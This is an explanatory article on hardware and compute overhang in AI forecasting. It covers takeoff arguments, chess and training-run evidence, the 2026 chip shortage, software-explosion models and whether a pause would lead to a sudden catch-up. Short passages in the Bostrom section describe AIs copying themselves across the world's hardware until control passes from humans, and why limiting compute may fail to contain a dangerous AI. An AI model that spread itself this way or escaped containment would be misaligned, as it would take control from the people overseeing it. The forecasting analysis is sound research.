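# Hardware overhang in AI forecasting: spare computing power, sudden progress and the case for or against a pause

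## What is a hardware overhang, and why would it make AI progress sudden?

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, exists when far more computing power is available than AI currently uses or needs, so that progress could jump when something allows AI to use the surplus. Forecasters began using the idea in the late 2000s to argue that human-level AI might arrive abruptly and in large numbers. It has since become part of the debate over whether to pause AI development, most visibly in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited it as a reason to build AI sooner.

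The usual definition of a hardware overhang comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies the term to a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software for one. Owners of that hardware could switch it to the new software, and many powerful systems would be running soon after the first. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, someone builds the first powerful AI at a very high price, and such systems stay rare.

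A million human-level machines would amount to a new workforce. A single one that cost as much to run as a big laboratory would be major scientific news, but it would hardly affect the labour market.

"Compute" is the computing power used for AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training builds a model once and takes a great deal of compute. Inference runs the finished model, and each running copy needs little compute by comparison. AI Impacts' definition describes an overhang of compute for inference.

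### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, already used the term "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He compared a processor of the time, which ticked two billion times a second, with a neuron, which fires perhaps a hundred times. He suspected that a midsize cluster of computers with the right program could think much faster than a person, even if it had less total computing power than a brain. Nobody knew how to write that program, so finding it could produce what he called a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

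Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made a proper argument for the intuition in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a forecast that several AI researchers and commentators had made in various forms. In this forecast, hardware keeps improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain will be cheap within a few decades. Somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI should exist before 2060.

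Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Anders Sandberg conceded much to them in his summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without anything close to a matching gain in machine intelligence. Better software often improved performance more than better hardware did. AI may have been waiting on rare insights that had to come one after another, in which case adding people would not speed it up. Sandberg suggested that ten thousand researchers working for one year likely cannot achieve more than a thousand working for ten years.

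Shulman and Sandberg then considered what would happen if the last obstacle was hardware, and what would happen if it was software. They assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows in proportion to the amount of fast hardware it has, because extra hardware can make the AI faster, run more copies of it, or perhaps make it cleverer.

Suppose the software for human-level AI is more or less ready, and researchers are only waiting for machines big enough to run it. The first team to succeed will use the largest machine it can afford, about as soon as it can afford it, and will have little left over for a second copy of the AI. More copies have to wait until chips get cheaper or factories make more of them. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, therefore begins no faster than hardware improves.

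Now suppose software is the last obstacle. Hardware becomes powerful enough to run a human-level AI, then keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, their computers are far more powerful than such an AI needs. The researchers can immediately run many copies, or a few copies very fast, so the takeoff can be sudden.

It follows that the transition will be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Someone optimistic about software should expect human-level AI soon, with a takeoff that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while a pessimist should expect a long wait and then a sudden jump. Sandberg, who called the whole transition the singularity, thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

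The argument has a weakness in its assumption that software arrives late because it depends on insights that extra researchers do not speed up. If ten thousand human researchers are no faster than a thousand, it is not obvious why ten thousand copies of a human-level AI would be. The same bottleneck would limit the effect of the copies, at least on AI research. Faster copies would help more than extra ones, since a machine that thinks a hundred times faster can work through a chain of insights one after another until it has to wait for an experiment. Extra copies would still matter a great deal for work that divides up easily, such as answering customers.

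Sandberg also considered two ways to shrink an overhang in advance. One was to deliberately slow Moore's law, the trend by which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every couple of years. The other was to remove the software obstacles early. He expected both to be very hard.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that human-level software, if somebody had it today, would fill the entire computing budget of one large project. One budget runs one copy. Suppose also that price-performance, the computing power per dollar, doubles every two years. If the software arrives *d* years late, the same budget runs

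$$\text{copies} = 2^{d/2}.$$

A ten-year delay gives 2⁵, or 32 copies, and a twenty-year delay gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Spending is the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from the software arriving later. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, ten years gives about 100 copies and twenty years about 10,000.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, made the same point without the arithmetic in a talk that David Wood (2011) quotes in *Future technology*. Tallinn said that hardware keeps improving every year that the algorithm remains unsolved, and that the first AI will probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed". In the toy model, each order of magnitude takes between six and seven years of delay, so "several" implies a wait of decades.

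The example assumes a good deal:

- The late software needs exactly as much compute as it would have needed at the start. If researchers also find leaner methods during the wait, the number of copies goes up.
- Price-performance keeps doubling on schedule, and a rush to buy chips does not push their price up.
- Nobody uses the cheaper hardware in the meantime to reach human level by some cruder, hungrier method. This is the assumption under most strain, since developers seldom leave useful hardware idle.
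- The budget stays fixed.

If the budget isn't fixed, more money can increase the number of copies just as a delay can. If the first copy impresses investors enough that they multiply the budget by ten, the ten-year delay yields 320 copies instead of 32, and software that arrives with no delay yields ten instead of one. Shulman and Sandberg's early case is therefore gradual only if the first team is already spending nearly as much as anyone would be willing to spend.

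Having 32 copies of an AI is different from having one AI that is 32 times as clever. Yudkowsky stressed this in *Hard Takeoff*, noting that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, although a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. He also doubted that more hardware would speed up progress proportionally. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI of middling design improve things only ten times as fast. That would still be a large speed-up, but far less than the proportional return that Shulman and Sandberg assumed.

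### Cheap hardware in Bostrom's model of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted takeoffs by length: a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. To compare them he used a schematic equation, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book:

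$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how little it gains from a given amount of effort. The equation shows that intelligence can rise quickly either because a lot of effort goes in or because the resistance is low. It has no units and can't be used by itself to make predictions.

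Hardware affects how hard an AI is to improve. Bostrom admitted that he could not tell how hard it would be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. But its owners could also make the system more capable by giving it more knowledge or buying it more computers, and in the short run, doubling the spending buys about twice as many. So even if research on the algorithms gets stuck at human level, the system as a whole may be easy to improve. Bostrom estimated that if a program runs on a single PC, a million dollars would multiply its hardware by thousands. A program that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up.

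An overhang can also raise the numerator. If some of the new copies work on AI research, the research effort grows with the number of copies, though the bottleneck on insights that worried Sandberg may limit this. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave this kind of self-improvement and "computing overhang" as the two main reasons why control could pass suddenly from humans to machines. They imagined AIs copying themselves across the world's hardware until they outnumbered people, with each perhaps running thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

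Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but with a reservation. A large project might build the first human-level AI on expensive supercomputers after Moore's law had ended. Extra hardware would then be expensive and slow to get, as in Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case.

Later in the book, in a chapter that Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), Bostrom said he thought faster progress in hardware would not be good on balance. When chips improve quickly, programmers spend less time exploring what each generation can do, so they are more likely to find the right program only after hardware has become more powerful than the program needs. The resulting overhang leaves people less time to react. It also means that a dangerous AI needs fewer computers, which makes it harder to contain by restricting its access to them. Finally, the overhang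 lets small and possibly careless projects compete with large ones.

### One term, several meanings

These writers were all thinking about the hardware needed to run AI. The term has since spread and its meaning has loosened. When Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI strategy, asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, he got several answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), he called that notion useless. The discussion below his post explains that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is meaningless unless one specifies how good the methods are.

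Stein-Perlman proposed that people either avoid the term or define it every time. If it had to have one official meaning, he preferred to say that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This sense, an overhang for training AI, matters most in the debate about a pause because a pause would most likely cap those runs.

A hypothetical example shows how the two senses differ. A company owns 100,000 chips. Its largest training run used 10,000 of them, and each copy of the finished model needs ten chips to run. The company could immediately start a training run ten times larger, or it could run 10,000 copies of its current model. If the largest training run had used all 100,000 chips instead, the company would have no overhang for training, but it could still run 10,000 copies once training ended.

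That second company also shows a gap in the 2010 argument. Hardware is its last obstacle, and it used all the computing power it had to train its first powerful model, so by Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning it should have no room for more copies. But they were thinking of an AI that needs most of its computing power to run. When training takes most of the computing power, the chips become available as soon as the model is finished, which creates an overhang for running AI even if the software was never delayed.

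On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, the wiki entry *Computing Overhang* applies the term when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones did. In the toy calculation, hardware grew while the compute the software needed stayed fixed. Here, the hardware can stay the same while better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress.

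The wiki's example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning, so a calculation that would have taken 82 years took about a minute. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is good evidence that software can matter more than hardware, but weak evidence for a sudden jump, because the gain took 15 years. Spread evenly over that period, the improvement in algorithms is a doubling about once a year, which is faster than Moore's law but still gradual.

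One reply to Stein-Perlman tried to clarify the concept by dividing it into overhang before and after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI of roughly human breadth and ability). A *pre-AGI* overhang exists to the extent that somebody could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest size they could reach at short notice. This might already be the case, either because today's methods, with obvious adjustments, need only a bigger run that somebody could afford, or because they fall short but a discoverable insight would make them sufficient.

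A *post-AGI* overhang is the room for improvement that remains once AGI exists. The replier first described it as a gap in compute, then corrected this to a gap in intelligence. By this they meant how much more capable a system could become on the compute that trained the first AGI, if AI itself helped to find better software. The replier wondered whether Altman had meant something like this.

Some forecasters now put numbers on how much more efficient AI software could become, a quantity closely related to the overhang. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) model progress after AI has taken over AI research. They assume that software could then become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, so even forecasters who agree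 on the definition of an overhang can disagree enormously about its size.

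## Is computing power likely to be lying unused when the advance comes?

Shulman and Sandberg's sudden takeoff depends on unused hardware accumulating while researchers look for the missing ideas. In 2014, during her reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace doubted that it would. If a project's AI ran on very little hardware, its developers could cheaply buy a lot more. She thought it would be surprising if they had not already done so, since extra hardware helps and can partly make up for bad software. She expected developers to use up every easy source of improvement before reaching human level, leaving little for a jump afterwards.

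James Fodor made much the same objection in a critique of Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff. He argued that an overhang could form only if researchers passed up available gains for years, developing a promising system on primitive machines and scaling it up only once it was nearly finished. Fodor thought any promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware its developers could get.

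This is a good objection when developers know that their method works better with more hardware, but it has less force when nobody has found the method yet. An overhang also doesn't require idle chips. The owner of a chip that now renders video games or runs chatbots could switch it to human-level AI if somebody wrote the software.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects large language models to stall short of human-level AI and a different algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, to replace them. He guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) would be enough to train such an AI from scratch and run it at human speed. If so, the world would already own enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

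Byrnes replies that if hardware is an easy source of improvement, something else must be holding progress back. For takeoff to be gradual, that bottleneck would have to be slow to remove even after the new AI has started to impress people, and he can't think of one that would be. A commenter suggested inefficiency, since the first versions of the new algorithm may need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain and researchers may take a while to close the gap. Developers would meanwhile add hardware to compensate, as Grace predicted.

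So the disagreement comes down to whether the clumsy early versions would be useful enough to attract money. Byrnes thinks they wouldn't, because he expects them to look irrelevant next to language models until they are perhaps 30 person-years of work, or less, from superintelligence. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. The figure of one gaming GPU depends on his view of what the brain computes, which few others share in such detail. Language models have also kept improving quickly since he wrote, which makes the stall he expects less likely, although an algorithm that needs much less computing power could still exist.

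### Modern chess on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built only for chess. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much of that hardware a better program would have made unnecessary. He took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and made slower versions of it by limiting the number of positions it could search. He ran 10,000 matches between the full-speed program, the slower versions and a series of older programs. He then used old speed benchmarks to estimate which year's computers could have searched as many positions as each slower version in tournament time.

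Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. He revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using speeds recorded for Stockfish itself on old processors. On these figures, Stockfish needed a home computer from 1997 to match Kasparov. PC programs did not reach his level until about 2006, so the overhang was still almost ten years.

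Hippke also ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) and found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over the same period, a good home computer had become about eight times faster. He attributed 50 to 70 percent of the improvement in play to better algorithms and the rest to faster hardware.

With hindsight, the computers of 1997 had a lot of unused potential. But chess programs never made a sudden jump, because programmers found the improvements one at a time. A factor of 32 over eight years is a doubling about every 19 months. Programmers also needed fast machines to find the improvements, since Stockfish's developers test a change by having the program play thousands of quick games. A team with only 1997 computers would have had a hard time developing the program, even though those computers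 could have run the finished version.

The chess results also bear on Byrnes's scenario, in which a new type of algorithm runs on hardware that people bought for something else. Neural-network chess programs beat conventional programs on modern machines, but they lost more of their strength on old machines. On a Pentium processor from the 1990s, the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play equally well, and Hippke warned that an old machine may be unable to run a large network at all. A new algorithm may need more memory than existing hardware has, or a different kind of chip.

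### The training runs that firms could afford in 2020

In July 2020, Andy Jones looked for an overhang in company budgets instead. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model that took roughly $5 million of compute to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones argued that any of them could pay for a training run 100 times larger, and he expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects within months.

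It didn't, and nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill" and thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely. He still believed the money was there, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he had assumed.

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is an increase of some 65 times in a little under three years. Epoch AI puts the growth of the largest training runs at about five times a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes

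$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 5} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}.$$

At first, this case counts against Grace and Fodor's objection. Developers did pass up available gains, because most of them did not yet believe that larger models would be so much better. But they used up the surplus over about three years, and it produced no sudden jump. A bigger training run needed chips as well as money. By Jones's own estimate, GPT-3 had used about one percent of the data-centre chips that Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, sold in a quarter. A run 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's worth, and several companies attempting one at the same time would not have had enough chips.

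### A million copies on the training cluster

Even a developer with no spare chips at all gets a large number back when training ends. A LessWrong user called devrandom estimated how many copies of a model those chips could run in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a model of that size. If each copy has to produce 40 tokens a second, then

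$$\text{copies} = \frac{24{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{40} = 1{,}200{,}000.$$

The estimate applies this ratio to a human-level AI. A larger model takes more computing power to run, but also more to train, so the training cluster grows with the model. Developers usually train larger models on more data too, which would further increase the number of copies. The number also depends on how fast the developer trains. If Meta had used half as many chips for twice as long, it would have ended up with the same model and enough chips to run 600,000 copies.

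Another commenter objected that memory would limit the number of copies long before processing speed did. All copies on a cluster can share the model's parameters, but each also needs its own working memory for the text and reasoning it is handling. Suppose human-level AI takes a model with 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's working memory is one percent of the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 100 terabytes and each copy adds one terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so each copy takes up about a dozen chips, and a million copies need around 10 million. The 24,000 chips in Meta's cluster would have room for fewer than 2,000 copies, though anyone who trained a model that large would own many more chips.

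How serious this memory limit is depends on what the copies do. Someone replied that AI companies charged only three to five times as much for the text a model writes as for the text it reads, which suggests that memory is not currently a crippling limit. The objector answered that those prices average over many short requests. A copy needs much more working memory to keep track of weeks of a project than to answer a customer's question, and the work of a fleet of AI researchers would presumably be closer to the long project.

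The post itself raised another way for the surplus to disappear. A group of weaker models working together might reach human level before any single model does, but would need more hardware. Developers would then use much of their capacity for running AI to reach that level, and would have less left for extra copies.

### The scramble for chips in 2026

Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the AI boom to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because the computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chipmakers were producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. They could easily adapt the designs for AI and move production over from other chips. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. Most of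 the overhang was in factory capacity rather than finished chips, so using it took years.

By the spring of 2026, AI companies were short of compute. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several leading developers feared they had bought too little, only months after talk of an AI bubble. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the GPU shortage had reached Nvidia's own research teams. *The Compute Crunch* (Ojha) reports that traffic through OpenAI's developer interface rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in roughly five months. At devrandom's 40 tokens a second per copy, producing 15 billion tokens a minute would take about six million copies running continuously, although much of the traffic is text that the models read rather than write.

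Part of the demand comes from AI agents, which plan, retry and call other software. According to Ojha, the same user needs 10 to 100 times as much compute with an agent as with a chatbot. Developers have found a way to turn extra hardware into better performance and are using it before human-level AI arrives, which is close to what Grace predicted.

The leading developers are short of chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that most of the world's AI computing power is in use elsewhere. It puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If a breakthrough made one company's software far more valuable than anyone else's, that company could try to rent or buy chips from their current users. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Newman reports that Elon Musk's xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre, which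 began with over 100,000 H100s, and was handing it to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

At Llama's ratio of 50 copies per chip, twenty million H100s would run a billion copies. If each copy needed as much memory as the 100-trillion-parameter model, they would run fewer than two million. Both figures assume that every owner stops using the chips for anything else, so the real number would be lower. It would still be large compared with the number of people working in AI research, which is far below two million.

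New capacity arrives slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long developers have to wait for it, according to how much they want to spend on compute:

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
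| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Some projects go faster, such as Colossus, which xAI finished in 122 days. But even with a breakthrough and unlimited money, a developer would rely mostly on chips that already exist or are on order for the first year, and would have to outbid other users for them. The size of an early jump therefore depends on the stock of chips at the time, and that stock is growing quickly.

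### Making room with better software

The current version of the takeoff argument does not require unused chips at the start. It relies on the kind of self-improvement Bostrom described, in which copies of an AI work on AI research. When they find algorithms that halve the compute each copy needs, the same cluster can run twice as many copies, even if every chip was already busy.

Davidson and Houlden quantify this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, written for the research group Forethought. They assume that a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while the company's compute stays fixed. They guess that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

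If the pace stays at eight times the old one for a year, the company gets eight years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of all recent AI progress to software and the other half to hardware, so those eight years equal four years of AI progress at the old overall rate.

The pace may change, however. Each improvement adds research labour, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. Davidson and Houlden represent the balance between these effects with a number, *r*. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. Their estimates run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they give about a 60 percent chance that progress speeds up after the initial boost. Progress eventually slows in any case, as the software nears its limits.

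They ran the model many times with different values and got these results:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top human experts into 30 million that are considerably more capable and think four times as fast. They have little confidence in the specific figures and say that guesswork strongly affects the results. Holding compute fixed is one of their safer assumptions over a single year, because data centres take a long time to build, and any new chips would add to the progress.

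The main objection is that research on AI also takes compute. A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm has to test it, often by training a model, and 900 times as much labour on the same cluster leaves each unit of labour with a 900th of the compute for experiments. The copies would also need some of those chips to run on. The model does include experiments. It combines labour *L* and compute for experiments *C* into research input as

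$$R = L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha},$$

leaving out constants. If α is one half, for example, 900 times the labour with the same compute gives 30 times the research input. This formula lets more labour make up for a lack of compute indefinitely, though less and less efficiently. If some experiments simply have to be large, research would instead hit a ceiling that no number of extra copies could lift. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would get past a tenfold gain in efficiency.

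The evidence for a milder bottleneck consists mostly of researchers' guesses. Five researchers estimated how much an AI workforce of this size would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, researchers thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by only 40 percent. The scenario involves a 900-fold cut for each unit of labour, far larger than the cut they were asked about.

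## Would a pause be followed by a sudden catch-up?

A pause could create an overhang even if no developer would choose to leave chips unused. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for three years. Chipmakers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, but no one may use them in a run above the cap. When the cap ends, the leading developers start far larger runs and make several years of progress in a few months.

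In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what would happen. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, and a three-year pause leaves AI three years behind for good. In the second, developers return to the level they would have reached without the pause. If they make up a share *f* of the lost time after a pause of *P* years, the lasting delay is

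$$\text{delay} = (1-f)\,P.$$

The first model sets *f* to 0 and the second sets it to 1. Stein-Perlman expects the true value to be somewhere in between, but he doesn't know where. The speed of the recovery matters too. Developers who took ten years to make up for a three-year pause would eventually catch up completely, but without a noticeable jump in progress.

### What a jump would require

Developers' ability to scale up quickly would cause a jump only if the cap ended abruptly or somebody evaded it. According to Stein-Perlman, the cap might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country's sudden advance. If the cap rose in steps, progress would be gradual.

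A pause is easier to evade if inspectors have to find smaller training runs. They could spot a run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than one of 10²⁰ FLOP. Any fixed threshold also gets harder to enforce over time, as more people come to own enough chips to cross it.

Developers must also be able to use a much larger training run well without having built the models in between. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Over the five years to 2023, this compounds to a factor of about 525 (3.5⁵), which gives a rough answer to his question.

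A training run of GPT-4's size in 2018 would then have performed only as well as a run 525 times smaller in 2023. With about five times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as GPT-3, the model would still have beaten it, but would have been much closer to GPT-3 than to GPT-4. Chips alone would not bring developers back to the old trend if research on algorithms had stopped as well.

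A developer would also do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman can't say how much better. New models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue and investment, attracting researchers, helping with the research itself and producing usage data. A pause would weaken all of these effects, so he thinks full catch-up is even less realistic than it first appears. How much it would weaken them depends on the kind of pause. If a cap applied only to training, for example, companies could keep selling their existing models.

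### The 32,000-fold jump

The LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023) makes a broader case against a jump, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that goes into better AI. Chipmakers would spend less on research and new factories, AI companies would hire fewer researchers and build less of the software that large training runs need, and fewer students would enter the field. Many of these steps must happen in order, so they might take nearly as long after a pause as without one. A sharp jump would be less surprising if the pause held back only one input.

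A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good at running models as the 3090 before it. Three more generations like that would multiply the compute a dollar buys by 4³, or 64. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64 for them. Companies would also be willing to spend more on a single run, perhaps twice as much each year, which adds a factor of 8. Altogether,

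$$64 \times 64 \times 8 = 32{,}768.$$

The hardware factor is much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three years cover about one and a half generations, not three. That reduces the factor from 64 to 8, even if every generation brings a fourfold gain. If price-performance doubles every two years, as in the earlier toy calculation, the factor is only 2.8.

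The factor for algorithms holds up better. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain each year, which compounds to a factor of 43 over three years.

The spending factor is probably too low. Epoch AI's figure of five times a year for the largest training runs already combines better chips with higher spending and longer runs. Over three years it gives 5³, or 125, compared with 512 in the comment. If better chips account for 2.8 of that, the rest is a factor of about 44, and most of it has to come from money. The whole product is now

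$$5^3 \times 3.5^3 \approx 5{,}400.$$

This is a sixth of the commenter's total but still more than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is roughly 2,000 on the same measure. Both growth rates describe the years up to about 2025. If AI systems are now speeding up AI research, the rate for algorithms is too low.

AI would also improve by a factor of 5,400 in three years without a pause, since that figure is based on normal growth rates. The pause makes a difference only if the whole factor is ready for use when the cap ends. The table below shows how much would be ready if the pause slowed some of the inputs. "Half as fast" means half as many doublings.

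| What happens during a three-year pause | Compute for the largest run | Algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 512 | 64 | 32,768 |
| Recent growth rates continue | 125 | 43 | 5,400 |
| Algorithms improve half as fast | 125 | 6.5 | 820 |
| Compute grows half as fast | 11 | 43 | 480 |
| Chips improve but spending stands still | 2.8 | 43 | 120 |
| Compute and algorithms both grow half as fast | 11 | 6.5 | 73 |

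The last row may be more realistic than the fourth, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation for the quality of algorithms, *A*, and the compute available for experiments, *E*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that its growth rate is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

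$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } E.$$

In the model, if compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast. The model assumes that research is limited by compute, not by a lack of researchers, which rules out the software explosion that Davidson and Houlden describe. There is some support for the model in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, whose performance rose with training compute at a similar rate despite their different algorithms. But that comparison tests the benefit of larger training runs, not whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

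A cap on the largest training runs might not reduce experiments. Developers could use the chips they had set aside for a giant run to test thousands of ideas on smaller models, and algorithms might improve faster for a while. Stein-Perlman doubts that research shifts so easily, partly because some improvements only work at large scale.

The disagreement is mostly about demand for chips. In reply to the calculation, the LessWrong post's author took the chip shortage at the time as evidence that chipmakers were cautious even during a boom, and suggested that they might become more cautious if demand from their biggest customers suddenly fell. The commenter answered that people buy chips for many things besides training the largest models, including video games and running existing AI. The 2026 market supports the commenter on this point, because much of the demand behind the current shortage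 comes from people using finished models, which a cap on training would still allow.

When the cap ended, a company that had built large data centres for its customers could switch some of them to training. But it would have to take chips away from paying users, and chips spread over many sites are harder to combine in one training run. The surplus of 2020 took about three years to use up, even though no law restricted its use.

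The length of the pause also matters. Another commenter thought that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years, and that people would start avoiding the field only if they expected the pause to last well over five years. A short pause would therefore leave chips and research almost on schedule, but little extra progress could build up. Much more could build up during a ten-year pause, but investors and students would have good reason to choose other fields.

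### Precedents in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, had stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving. After the interruption, the better input should have let the technology grow unusually fast back towards its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress.

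The closest match to a sudden catch-up after a pause was the land speed record. Drivers stopped improving it in 1939 because of the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947 they made little progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Few people put serious money into the record, so a comparable advance might have reached a more important technology sooner.

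Progress in optical cables followed almost exactly the expected curve, with steady growth, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer to develop and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists replaced a design that had reached its limits with a new one.

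Heninger used Prohibition, which outlawed alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, as an example of a ban that a government later reversed. He couldn't find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

He also considered nuclear power, where reactors got steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope construction costs will fall tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

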